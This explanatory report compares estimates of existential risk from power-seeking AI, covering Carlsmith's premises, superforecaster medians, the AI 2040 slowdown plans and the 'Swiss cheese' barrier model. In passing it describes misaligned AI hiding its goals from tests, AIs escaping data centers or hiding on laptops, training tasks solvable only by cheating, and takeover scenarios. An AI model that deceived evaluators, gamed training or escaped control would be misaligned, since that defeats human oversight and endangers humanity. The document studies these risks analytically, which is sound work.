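Garfinkel's review, another set of answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, explains his technical optimism with the example of a couch potato who makes plans and understands how power works, but mostly stays at home playing video games. Garfinkel finds it odd to describe this person as having a delicate balance of objectives, such that they would seek power if one objective were slightly off. Carlsmith replied that developers would need an AI that was as harmless as a couch potato and also much better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. But he granted that some excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes in other respects.

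Thorstad, a philosopher, would dominate any such comparison. The product of his probabilities is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, and his 0.1% for the difficulty premise accounts for almost half of that gap on a log scale. He wanted a stronger positive argument that AI systems with very different goals would seek power. Logarithms give great influence to extreme answers like his, because 0.1% is as far from 1% as 10% is from 100%.

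### Reading the premises differently

Some of these gaps may exist because the reviewers read the same words differently. Open Philanthropy asked for only a loose sense of each reviewer's view and acknowledged that the claims were imprecise. Garfinkel was unsure what counts as disempowering humanity. He asked whether the world of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, where software copies of human minds dominate, would qualify, and could see a case for either answer. Carlsmith called it an edge case if people had given up power through a series of voluntary trades that they would have rejected on reflection.

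A reviewer who counts a mostly voluntary handover as disempowerment will tend to give premise 5 a higher probability and premise 6 a lower one. Another reviewer might expect the same future but exclude such cases and do the reverse, in which case their disagreement would be about definitions. Combining the two premises reduces this problem, and the combined share for Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner is 50%.

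Other answers are hard to interpret. The second anonymous reviewer gave the first premise 99% but may have meant 0.99%, and Carlsmith suspects that this reviewer also misread the last premise.

Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask for reviews, so the reviewers were not a random sample of experts. Carlsmith notes that an academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this format. The answers can show how particular people disagreed, but not how common each view was among experts, even in 2021.

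### What AI progress has changed

About a fifth of the reviewers' disagreement was over whether powerful planning systems would be possible by 2070. AI progress since 2021 has made much of that dispute outdated. Aschenbrenner put the probability at 25% because he thought long-range planning and an understanding of power were much harder to build than a human-level language model. David Wallace put it at 10%. Soares put it at 85%, partly because experts could no longer name many specific things that AI would be unable to do for a long time. The examples he could still give were good computer programming and theorem proving, and AI systems can now do both.

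AI systems have also become good at predicting events. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems now do about as well on this benchmark as superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. On questions from prediction markets, one system ranks above the superforecasters' median forecast. This makes an estimate of 10% by 2070 look much too low, though it doesn't prove that such systems could carry out plans to gain power.

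If both Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner now gave the first premise 100% and kept their other figures, the ratio between their products would fall from 84 to 27, and disempowerment would account for 47% of the remaining gap. But Aschenbrenner's figures for difficulty and disempowerment should probably rise if dangerous systems arrive sooner than he expected. He wrote that his longer timelines were an important part of his optimism about alignment, because people would have more experience and better tools by the time those systems arrived.

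Soares also said he would give much better odds of a safe outcome if artificial general intelligence arrived after 2070. An early date leaves less time for careful work, so the first premise contains part of the disagreement about technical and institutional failure.

### Soares's estimate and the difficulty of alignment

Soares reached his 2021 estimate of 77% by multiplying 85% for the first premise, 95% for alignment being hard in Carlsmith's sense, and 95% for the resulting systems causing an existential catastrophe. His quick answers to the six premises multiply to 69%, about 13 times Carlsmith's product. The difficulty premise accounts for 31% of that gap and the disempowerment premise for 33%.

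In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argues that humanity could fail even if alignment is not extremely hard, because it may still be too hard to finish before somebody deploys a disastrous system. Extending the short time available would take coordination across the whole of civilization, which he considers us incapable of organizing. He also doesn't expect AI researchers to become much more competent about alignment before such a system is deployed. The gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's therefore doesn't by itself show that he thought the technical problem was far harder than Carlsmith did.

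Much of this counts as institutional failure if the standard of care gives developers decades, but it may count as technical failure if the standard gives them two years, because Soares doesn't say how long careful developers would need. He also thinks the science is hard. He compares hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that a program will have no bugs, and he thinks that making an AI defer to people at every level would take far more understanding of its inner workings than anyone has.

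His reasons for putting 95% on disempowerment are also partly technical and partly institutional. He thinks few systems will be powerful enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone, so there may be no survivable warning. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. He described the coronavirus pandemic as a $10 trillion warning about biological risks, then predicted that governments would still not ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them.

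Carlsmith found the research example fairly compelling. But he thought that an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans, and perhaps to countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centers. Soares agreed that such an attack might change people's minds but thought it very unlikely that an AI would do that much damage and no more. Here they disagreed more about how quickly AI becomes unstoppable than about how people would respond to a clear disaster.

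Soares also sketched an argument about survival that separates technical from institutional causes better than Carlsmith's premises do. In this argument, humanity would need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that handled the problem competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions would give a 22.5% chance of survival, though Soares stressed that these were not his own numbers. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, for example if a less competent research community solved an easy problem.

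### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also funded a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith presents the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered the questions alone. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. It then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. After a last round of updates in May 2023, it took the median of everyone's latest forecasts:

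| Premise | Carlsmith | Working alone, 2022 (median) | After discussion, 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of the six figures** | **5%** | **0.9%** | **0.2%** |
| **Direct overall estimate** | **5%** | **0.3%** | **1%** |

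The superforecasters of 2023 thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that dangerous systems would be much easier to build than safe ones, but they were far more confident that this would not end in catastrophe. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, while those for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%.

The logarithm method also works when some answers widen the gap and others narrow it. Disempowerment accounts for 65% of the gap between Carlsmith's product and theirs, while difficulty accounts for −12%, because their higher figure for difficulty narrows it. As with Aschenbrenner, we can't read the low figure for disempowerment as confidence in institutions alone, because it could also reflect a belief that misaligned systems will have limited abilities.

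In 2023, the direct estimate was about five times the product. The multiple-stage fallacy is one possible explanation, and the survey included a question about it. But multiplying medians can also mislead, because the person in the middle on one premise may be at an extreme on another. In 2022, the direct estimate was only a third of the product, so these results don't show that splitting the argument into premises always lowers the estimate. Some individuals were also inconsistent. One forecaster's six answers multiply to 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%.

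The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Carlsmith notes that the 40% is technically compatible with their 80% for the first premise because the definitions differ, but he questions whether the difference justifies such a large gap.

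Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat but did not move far toward the superforecasters' 1%. Their written reviews had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on the last premise, which he considers largely a matter of ethics. But he acknowledges that good forecasters may be better than others at weighing familiar considerations, and that their written arguments might not show this skill.

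## Risk estimates that assume a given level of care

Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters estimated risk given how they expected people to behave, so their views of developers affect nearly every figure they gave. A more direct method is to estimate the risk of catastrophe twice, first assuming that people develop AI with a specified level of care, then assuming that they take less. The difference between the two estimates is the risk that the extra care would remove.

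The philosopher Toby Ord used a rough version of this method in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six from all causes, and at one in ten from unaligned AI alone. Both figures account for the serious response he expected from humanity as the dangers grew. If people carried on as before, he thought the total risk would be substantially higher, like playing Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun instead of one.

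The expected response removes one of the two bullets from a gun with six chambers, which halves the risk from 33% to 17%. Ord thought people might remove the second bullet too if they really tried, so the remaining half doesn't measure technical failure. The comparison also covers every existential risk, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so it doesn't show how much of the risk from AI depends on the response.

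### Five courses of action

The AI Futures Project, a US research nonprofit, published a much more detailed example, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence that ends badly. *AI 2040* recommends a course in which the US and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Two of its six authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, also reviewed Carlsmith's report.

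In 2029, with AI close to automating AI research, a US president has to choose what to do. The authors describe five courses:

- **Plan A, a verified slowdown.** The US and China agree to develop AI more slowly and to let each other check that they are doing so. Companies publish almost everything about how they train their most advanced systems.
- **Plan B, sabotage.** The US disrupts China's AI program and spends the extra lead on safety.
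- **Plan C, spending the lead.** The leading company gives up part of its lead to do safety work.
- **Plan D, racing.** Companies go at almost full speed and spend a small share of their resources on safety, but at least 1%.
- **Plan S, a halt.** Countries stop developing more capable AI for at least a few years, while existing systems keep running.

Lifland estimated how most of these courses would turn out in a supplement to the scenario, and Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports the figures. The supplement adds a Plan C+, in which domestic regulation slows US companies by at least two months. The last column of the table is 100% minus Lifland's chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI:

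| Course | Chance that it happens (range across five authors) | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Risk of misaligned takeover (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Verified slowdown | 3–15% | About 6 years | 28% |
| B. Sabotage | 8–15% | About 2–3 years | 50% |
| C+. Domestic regulation | 8–25% | About 1.5 years | 55% |
| C. Spending the lead | 10–20% | About 1.1 years | 60% |
| D. Racing | 25–50% | About 1 year | 75% |
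| S. Halt | No separate figure | Not estimated | Not estimated |

All five authors who gave odds consider racing the most likely course. Their odds for Plan A are less settled. A summary published with 80,000 Hours' interview of Kokotajlo puts the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5% to 20%. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D.

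The supplement also lists how much safety work each course allows, which makes its levels of care easier to compare than most. Racing leaves time for 200 researcher-years, while Plan A allows a million, half of what Bensinger asked people to imagine in his 2021 survey. Plan A also gives safety research 200,000 times as much computing power as racing does.

### Subtracting one estimate from another

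In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues. According to the accompanying summary, he estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A.

"More likely than not" could mean anything above 50%. Assume, purely for illustration, that it means 60%:

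60% − 15% = 45 percentage points

On these numbers, a slowdown would remove three-quarters of the risk. But 60% is probably too low for Kokotajlo. Hamamoto reports that in the group's comparison of the plans, he gives only a 10% chance of avoiding misaligned takeover under Plan D. That puts the risk at 90% and the difference at 75 points.

The 15% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the group's figures. The authors individually put the risk of misaligned takeover under Plan A at 19% to 30%. If every such takeover counts as a total catastrophe, the total risk can't be lower than the risk of takeover. Kokotajlo may not count every takeover that way, or the two figures may assume different things. Lifland's estimates concern what happens if governments *attempt* a plan from early 2029, and some attempts will fail. Kokotajlo's 15% may assume that they carry it out. Medical researchers similarly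 distinguish between the patients they assign to a treatment and the patients who complete it, who often do better.

Lifland's figures are better suited to subtraction, because one person estimated the same outcome under each course of action. Compared with racing, Lifland estimates that a verified slowdown would lower the risk from 75% to 28%, or by 47 points. Sabotage would lower it by 25 points, domestic regulation by 20, and spending the lead by 15.

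The excess risk from haste is smaller than those 47 points, because the overall estimate has to allow for the chance that companies don't race. If the chances are 10% for Plan A, 10% for B, 20% for C+, 20% for C and 40% for D, Lifland's risks average 61%, and the excess risk from haste is 33 points. These weights are invented, but each falls within the authors' range. Someone who compared Plan A with a race that was certain to happen would overstate how much a slowdown could reduce their own total estimate.

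The individual estimates also show that the authors roughly agree about the risk of takeover in a careful world but disagree about the risk in a careless one. Their figures for Plan A span only 11 points. Their figures for Plan D, which they assessed on somewhat looser assumptions, range from 45% for Ryan Greenblatt to 90% for Kokotajlo. Even without their exact figures for Plan A, we can calculate that Greenblatt thinks racing adds between 15 and 26 points of risk, and Kokotajlo between 60 and 71.

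The estimates for Plan C are just as far apart. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, put the risk of takeover at about 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. So Greenblatt thinks a few months of extra care would provide most of the risk reduction that a slowdown could, while Kokotajlo thinks most of the risk would remain.

Six people who wrote a plan together probably have similar views of how well it would work. Others are much less optimistic, including Nate Soares, who argues that Plan A would fail.

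### The risk that remains under a slowdown

The 28% risk that remains under Plan A reflects institutional as well as technical failure, because the plan gives governments the option to stop. In the mid-2030s, they hold AI at about the level of top human experts, and they can keep it there for as long as alignment remains unsolved. A catastrophe therefore requires somebody to misjudge the danger or abandon the agreement.

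Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators mistakenly approve a dangerous AI system, probably in the early years, when they have the least experience. His example is a company in China that develops a way for AI systems to learn very quickly on the job, which also happens to break the methods that keep them aligned. Because research is public, people everywhere see what the company is doing. The Chinese regulator thinks the work is fine, but the US disagrees.

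The agreement's ultimate sanction is to destroy the other side's new data centers, but the US would lose its own in return, so it would use that sanction only against something terrifying. If the new method is merely worrying, the US might impose tariffs instead, and the company might carry on.

The second danger is that the agreement collapses, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI. The countries would then start racing again with more computing power than they had before the deal. To prevent this, each side would build its new data centers where the rival can easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal fails, both sides lose what they have built since signing it.

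A collapsed treaty is an institutional failure, but a regulator's mistake could be technical or institutional. The AI might hide its goals so well that no test available to a careful regulator would find them, or the regulator might ignore a good test because a company lobbied hard. To find the technical share, an estimator would have to divide the remaining risk again, and the published figures don't include this breakdown.

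Some of the bad outcomes under Plan A don't involve misalignment. Lifland gives a 72% chance of avoiding misaligned takeover but only a 42% chance of what he calls a great future. In many of the futures that avoid takeover but aren't great, AI might do exactly what its owners want.

### Playing out the plans

The group draws on its own judgement and on about 100 tabletop exercises it has run, in which people play presidents, company heads and AI systems. Most exercises begin a few months before AI can automate AI research. Players take six or seven turns, which cover roughly a year, and try to do what their characters would do.

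Kokotajlo says in the 80,000 Hours interview that in a typical game, the US and China race each other, as do the American companies, while the president and the companies struggle for control. By the end, superintelligent systems run so much of the world that they could easily take over if misaligned. Leaders often change their minds abruptly after an incident, such as an AI escaping from a data center, but usually too late. In one game, several companies' AI systems warned that they couldn't safely align their successors and recommended a pause, but the people in charge told them to go faster.

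At the start of about ten of the exercises, the organizers told players that the US and China had already informally agreed to something like Plan A, and left them to work out the details. On average, these games went much better than the others, but a few still ended in disaster.

In one, governments limited computing power without making research public. They kept tightening the limit, so few people could study advanced AI and the AI systems could not help with the research. After several years, researchers knew little more about alignment than at the start. A new US administration then removed the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened roughly twice.

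In another game, alignment worked. The US president used obedient AI systems to become a dictator, then agreed with Xi Jinping to divide the world between them. Europe and many Americans tried to stop this and failed.

Games like these can expose weaknesses that are easy to miss when reading a plan. Players discovered, without setting out to show it, that a treaty that gains ten years helps little if researchers can't use the time. Games can also produce situations nobody had planned for. In about four games, most data centers had shut down under an international agreement while one or two governments ran small secret projects and a rogue AI hid on scattered laptops. The organizers ran out of time before finding out who would win.

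But the games can't measure how hard alignment is. The person playing the AI systems decides whether those systems are aligned, so the players set the technical difficulty themselves. Some races end well only because that player decided the AI systems had been aligned all along.

The games can't provide probabilities either. About three of the ten games ended in failure, which is close to Lifland's 28%, but that result would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% even if the games were a random sample of possible futures. They aren't a random sample. The same people designed the starting situations and wrote the scenarios, and some of the games were part of their research for *AI 2027*, so a game that resembles that scenario isn't independent evidence for it.

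### How much time is enough?

Two people who both say "careful" may have very different amounts of time in mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlines a law under which companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He would add mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if humans had to do all the research themselves.

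The two proposals cover different periods. Amodei's wait could apply more than once, so a company that built four much stronger models in a row would wait 8 to 12 months in total. Kokotajlo's proposal covers all the time from today's systems to an aligned superintelligence. The gap is still very large, and the technical share of the risk depends on which standard an estimator chooses.

Kokotajlo expects the work to take so long partly because a misaligned AI may behave well in tests, so developers can't simply see what went wrong and fix it. He also expects AI designs to change several times on the way to superintelligence. Each change could break the existing safety methods, and developers may have to abandon a training run and start again.

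He also expects a safety tax, meaning that developers may need extra time to make their systems safe. Today's AI systems do much of their reasoning in a readable chain of thought. A system that reasoned in strings of numbers instead of words might be more efficient but much harder to monitor. If it were five times as efficient, any company that kept using readable reasoning would fall behind. A slowdown would let every company keep using it. Companies could also spend more time cleaning up their training data, which now includes some programming tasks that an AI can complete only by cheating.

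Despite all this, Kokotajlo thinks people could probably solve alignment within a decade if AI does most of the work. Plan A would get there in stages:

1. Several AI systems from different companies monitor everything an AI does, while other teams try to get dangerous behavior past them.
2. Researchers redesign and retrain the systems until they are honest and cooperative in ordinary conditions, though perhaps not in every possible situation.
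3. Huge numbers of these systems do alignment research.
4. Their work leads to new kinds of AI whose safety people can understand much better, or even prove.

Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers that think 100 times as fast as people. In one year they would do 100 billion researcher-years of work, 50,000 times the effort in Bensinger's survey. In 60 days, each would have more than 16 years to think, although experiments would still take time. With that workforce, Amodei's wait would be long. But this would help only after the second stage, which Kokotajlo expects to take a couple of years even with huge investment. Before then, nobody would know whether the AI researchers were doing honest work. Anyone whose estimate assumes "two years of care" therefore needs to state whether trustworthy AI is available at the start.

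### Would the slowdown itself reduce the risk?

A world that agrees on a slowdown probably differs from ours in other ways. Scott Alexander, a blogger who did some of the writing for the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in it, while other countries behave as they normally would. This is a sensible way to test a plan, because a plan that fails even with wise leaders isn't worth trying. But it makes the scenario a poor guide to what a treaty would do under less wise leaders.

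Invented numbers show how large the problem could be. Suppose one world in five has capable governments:

| | Share of worlds | Risk without a deal | Risk with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable governments | 20% | 40% | 15% |
| Less capable governments | 80% | 75% | 50% |

In this example, a deal lowers the risk of catastrophe by 25 percentage points whether or not governments are capable. But if capable governments always sign a deal and the others never do, the risk is 15% in worlds with a deal and 75% in worlds without one. The deal accounts for only 25 points of that 60-point difference, and the other 35 come from how capable the governments are.

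The error can also go the other way. Governments may agree to slow down only after something frightening shows them that alignment is very hard. Suppose a deal to slow down cuts the risk from 90% to 50% if alignment is hard, and from 30% to 10% if it is easy. If governments sign only when alignment is hard, the risk is 50% with a deal and 30% without one, so the deal seems to increase risk even though it reduces it in both cases.

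Both errors disappear if the slowdown is imposed from outside. The tabletop exercises come fairly close, because the organizers give players a deal whether or not they would have reached one themselves. Lifland's estimates also start from an attempt at a fixed date, although readers can't tell how wise he assumes the governments making it are.

Each plan also combines several kinds of care. In Lifland's figures, moving from racing to spending the lead adds about a month between automated coding and AI capable of takeover, and lowers the risk by 15 points. Moving from there to domestic regulation adds about five months but lowers the risk by only 5 points. The first step probably lowers the risk more because a company willing to give up part of its lead is also more careful in other ways. Plan A changes even more at once. It adds public research, outside monitoring and far more computing power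 for safety as well as extra years, so the 47 points don't measure the effect of the extra years alone.

More delay is not always safer, and Alexander gives several reasons why a long slowdown could fail. Arms control agreements tend to break down. The New START treaty between the US and Russia expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The group estimates that about 1.5% of AI chips could escape inspection, and that a secret project using them might gain a decisive advantage after a little over a decade. Better chips and algorithms could eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous system, which no treaty could easily prevent.

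For similar reasons, the authors recommend Plan A over a halt, although they think a halt might be better. They expect even a well-run halt to collapse within a decade or so, and because it would freeze AI's capabilities, researchers would have learned less about alignment by the time the race resumed. Kokotajlo says he might switch to supporting a halt if he became convinced that such agreements could last for decades. The missing figures for Plan S would be especially useful for measuring technical failure, since a halt could give researchers more time than any other course. But anyone making such an estimate would have to say whether it assumes that the halt lasts or only that governments begin one.

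## Splits by barrier to catastrophe and by type of catastrophe

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), lists four barriers to catastrophe, including a lasting halt to AI development, and calculates the risk as the probability that all four fail. These barriers mix technical and institutional causes, much as Carlsmith's premises do. Other researchers divide the probability of catastrophe among types, such as AI takeover, war and misuse, which shows how much of a person's total estimate has nothing to do with misaligned AI.

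### Four barriers

Humanity survives if at least one of these barriers holds:

- **Technical plateau**: scientific obstacles stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau**: humanity bans the research that would make them extremely powerful.
- **Alignment**: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight**: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

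This is a "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which each layer of protection has holes and an accident happens only if something gets through every layer. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. They count humanity as destroyed if it dies out, if its population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count a world in which AI systems govern but leave people largely free in their personal lives.

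The risk is the product of four conditional probabilities:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | neither plateau) × P(oversight fails | all the others fail)

The paper works through the calculation for five imaginary people. Each percentage is the chance that a barrier holds if the earlier ones have failed:

| Barrier | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
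|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

The pessimist gives each barrier nine times the chance of failing that the strong optimist does, so across four barriers the pessimist's estimate of the overall risk is 6,561 times as large. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Recent AI progress has made a technical plateau much less plausible. Without that barrier, the moderate optimist's estimate doubles to 12.5%.

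### Which barriers are technical?

A technical plateau would mean that there was no dangerous system to align. Like Carlsmith's first premise, it measures neither technical nor institutional failure.

A ban is the most institutional barrier. The whole world would have to agree to it, although each country would have a reason to keep developing AI. The philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that unrest over lost jobs could lead to a ban. In their replies to critics, published in December 2025, Cappelen and colleagues answer that such unrest has usually only delayed automation. One exception they give is New Jersey, where an old law inspired partly by worries about automation still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline. But unrest among unemployed Americans would have little influence on AI policy in China.

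Alignment depends on how people treat AI systems as well as on technical work. Cappelen and colleagues expect conflict partly because people plan to control AI and will compete with it for resources. They think AI systems might be more willing to coexist with people who gave them rights.

Oversight is both technical and institutional. The technical problem is that a system able to destroy humanity needs extremely reliable safeguards, because small risks accumulate over time. A 0.1% risk each year adds up to about 5% over 50 years and 63% over 1,000. AI can help improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect new capabilities to sometimes advance faster than the safeguards do.

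The institutional problem is that people may not stop at an AI they can control. Developers with a perfectly safe AI could often make it much more powerful by giving up a little control, and over a long enough period the temptation might be overwhelming. Oversight can therefore fail because nobody knows how to control powerful AI, or because people who know how keep giving up control to make it more powerful.

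To find the excess risk from haste, we would have to estimate the barriers twice, at different levels of care. Here is an invented example that starts with the alignment fan's figures and leaves the chance of a technical plateau at 10%:

| Assumption | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People behave as expected | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Developers are more careful | 20% | 70% | 60% | 8.6% |
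| They are also very likely to stop | 90% | 70% | 60% | 1.1% |

Haste adds 13 percentage points of risk if careful developers are no more likely than others to accept a ban, and more than 20 points if they are very likely to accept one.

### When barriers fail together

The multiplication is exact if each probability assumes that the earlier barriers have failed. But it is easy to judge each barrier on its own and multiply the results anyway. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay about a different chain of stages, calculates that even if each stage is 90% likely to go wrong, the chance that all of them do is only 59%. A commenter objected that someone who is mistaken about one stage is probably mistaken about the others too.

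An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of all possible worlds are favorable and half are not, and that three barriers (a ban, alignment and oversight) are much weaker in the unfavorable ones:

| Worlds | Share | Chance that each barrier fails | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 50% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Unfavorable | 50% | 80% | 51.2% |
| **Overall** | | **50%** | **26%** |

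Each of the three barriers fails half the time. The chance that all three fail is 26%, compared with 12.5% if they were independent. With a 50% chance of a technical plateau, the risk of destruction is 13% instead of 6.25%.

Whether that 13% is technical or institutional depends on what makes a world favorable. If it is competent government, which helps to enforce a ban, fund alignment research and monitor AI systems, then making every government competent would cut the risk from 13% to 0.4%, so almost all of it is institutional. But the same barrier probabilities could arise from a technical fact, such as whether dangerous AI systems misbehave visibly early on. Early misbehavior would encourage a ban, help researchers see what to fix and make dangerous systems easier to detect. More care couldn't change whether it happens, so much more of the risk might be technical.

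*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) makes a related criticism of the 6.25% estimate. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half of the promising methods of oversight need aligned AI, the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed drops from 50% to 25%, and the risk rises to 9.4%. Grossi also treats a ban as a crude method of oversight. If a third of the methods need aligned AI and another third need a ban, the risk is 10.4%.

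These figures depend on how we divide the methods into categories, since Grossi gives each category equal weight. Cappelen and colleagues also defined their 50% as the chance that oversight works after the other barriers have failed, so it should already allow for the loss of aligned helpers. Grossi's calculation is really a reason to doubt that anyone starting from ignorance should choose 50%.

One barrier can also weaken another. Grossi imagines that a frightening accident leads to an attempted ban and that funding for AI research disappears. If AI then becomes extremely powerful anyway, mostly by improving itself, people will have only outdated methods for overseeing it. Trying to ban AI and failing could therefore be worse than not trying.

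Successful safety work can cause a similar problem. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system that could destroy a small city in 2030. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research. A system built ten years later gets around the same technology and destroys humanity. The earlier technical success prevented an accident that might have changed how institutions behaved.

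The authors recommend preparing to use any accidents to win support for a ban, but they don't recommend causing them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh still worries about regulators who keep safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident. Such regulators would be using the victims merely as a means to protect everyone else.

### What the barriers leave out

Humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives the example of many superhuman AI systems, perhaps all misaligned, that prevent one another from taking over. Nobody detects or disables them, so this isn't oversight in the usual sense. An estimator who omits such possibilities will overestimate the risk, so Dung regards the resulting estimate as an upper bound. Arguments like Carlsmith's, which can miss routes to catastrophe, give a lower bound. Dung recommends using both.

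Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they overestimate the risk by much. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend could stay away for an unlisted reason, but they think this is unlikely. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because people have far more experience with parties than with superhuman AI.

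Adding a barrier called "other" doesn't solve the problem. Grossi points out that if this barrier has a 50% chance of holding, the moderate optimist's risk falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. If "other" contains four separate barriers, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.4%.

The two bounds also need to cover the same outcome. Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% are hard to treat as a range because Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while the other covers thousands of years. An AI government that left people free in their personal lives might also count as a catastrophe for Carlsmith but not for Cappelen and colleagues.

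Other critics question individual barriers. Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that conflicting goals needn't end in destruction. Nation-states have conflicting goals and seek power, but this alone gives us little reason to expect them to destroy humanity. The authors reply that states deter one another because they have comparable power, but people may not be able to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They add that they never claimed alignment was extremely unlikely.

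Vredenburgh argues that a technical plateau might not prevent a catastrophe. A financial crisis can happen when many connected banks gradually become fragile and a shock brings them down together, even if no single bank is all-powerful. Widespread use of fairly ordinary AI could weaken society in the same way. The authors reply that AI able to cause extinction over centuries would count as extremely powerful under their definition, so this scenario wouldn't be a plateau. Their reply keeps the model consistent, but it also makes a technical plateau less likely than the name suggests.

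They also acknowledge that the US and China could fight a nuclear war over AI without building extremely powerful systems. A list of barriers against powerful AI doesn't cover that risk.

### Types of catastrophe

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked researchers about war as well as misaligned AI. In August 2020, they contacted 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey told them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then asked how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that happened:

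| Scenario | What happens | Is the AI misaligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Yes |
| Influence-seeking AI | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people lose all control over the future | Yes |
| Easily measured goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence | Yes |
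| War | Developments in AI make a war between humans much worse | Not necessarily |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe | Not necessarily |
| Other | Anything else | Either |

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. The median total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50%, which is more than the sum of their three medians because different respondents put high probabilities on different scenarios. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more. Most respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options.

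Respondents' median confidence in these answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6. About 69% had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since joining the field. The survey is also more than six years old.

Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports results that Clarke and colleagues left out of their public summary. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was about 10%, or about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent one. Like the reduction in risk that Ord expected people to achieve, this difference measures only how much respondents expected such efforts to help.

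People in government and policy gave somewhat higher probabilities to war and misuse, while people in technical work gave somewhat higher probabilities to technical failures. Both groups may know more about the dangers in their own field, or they may have chosen the field because those dangers worried them.

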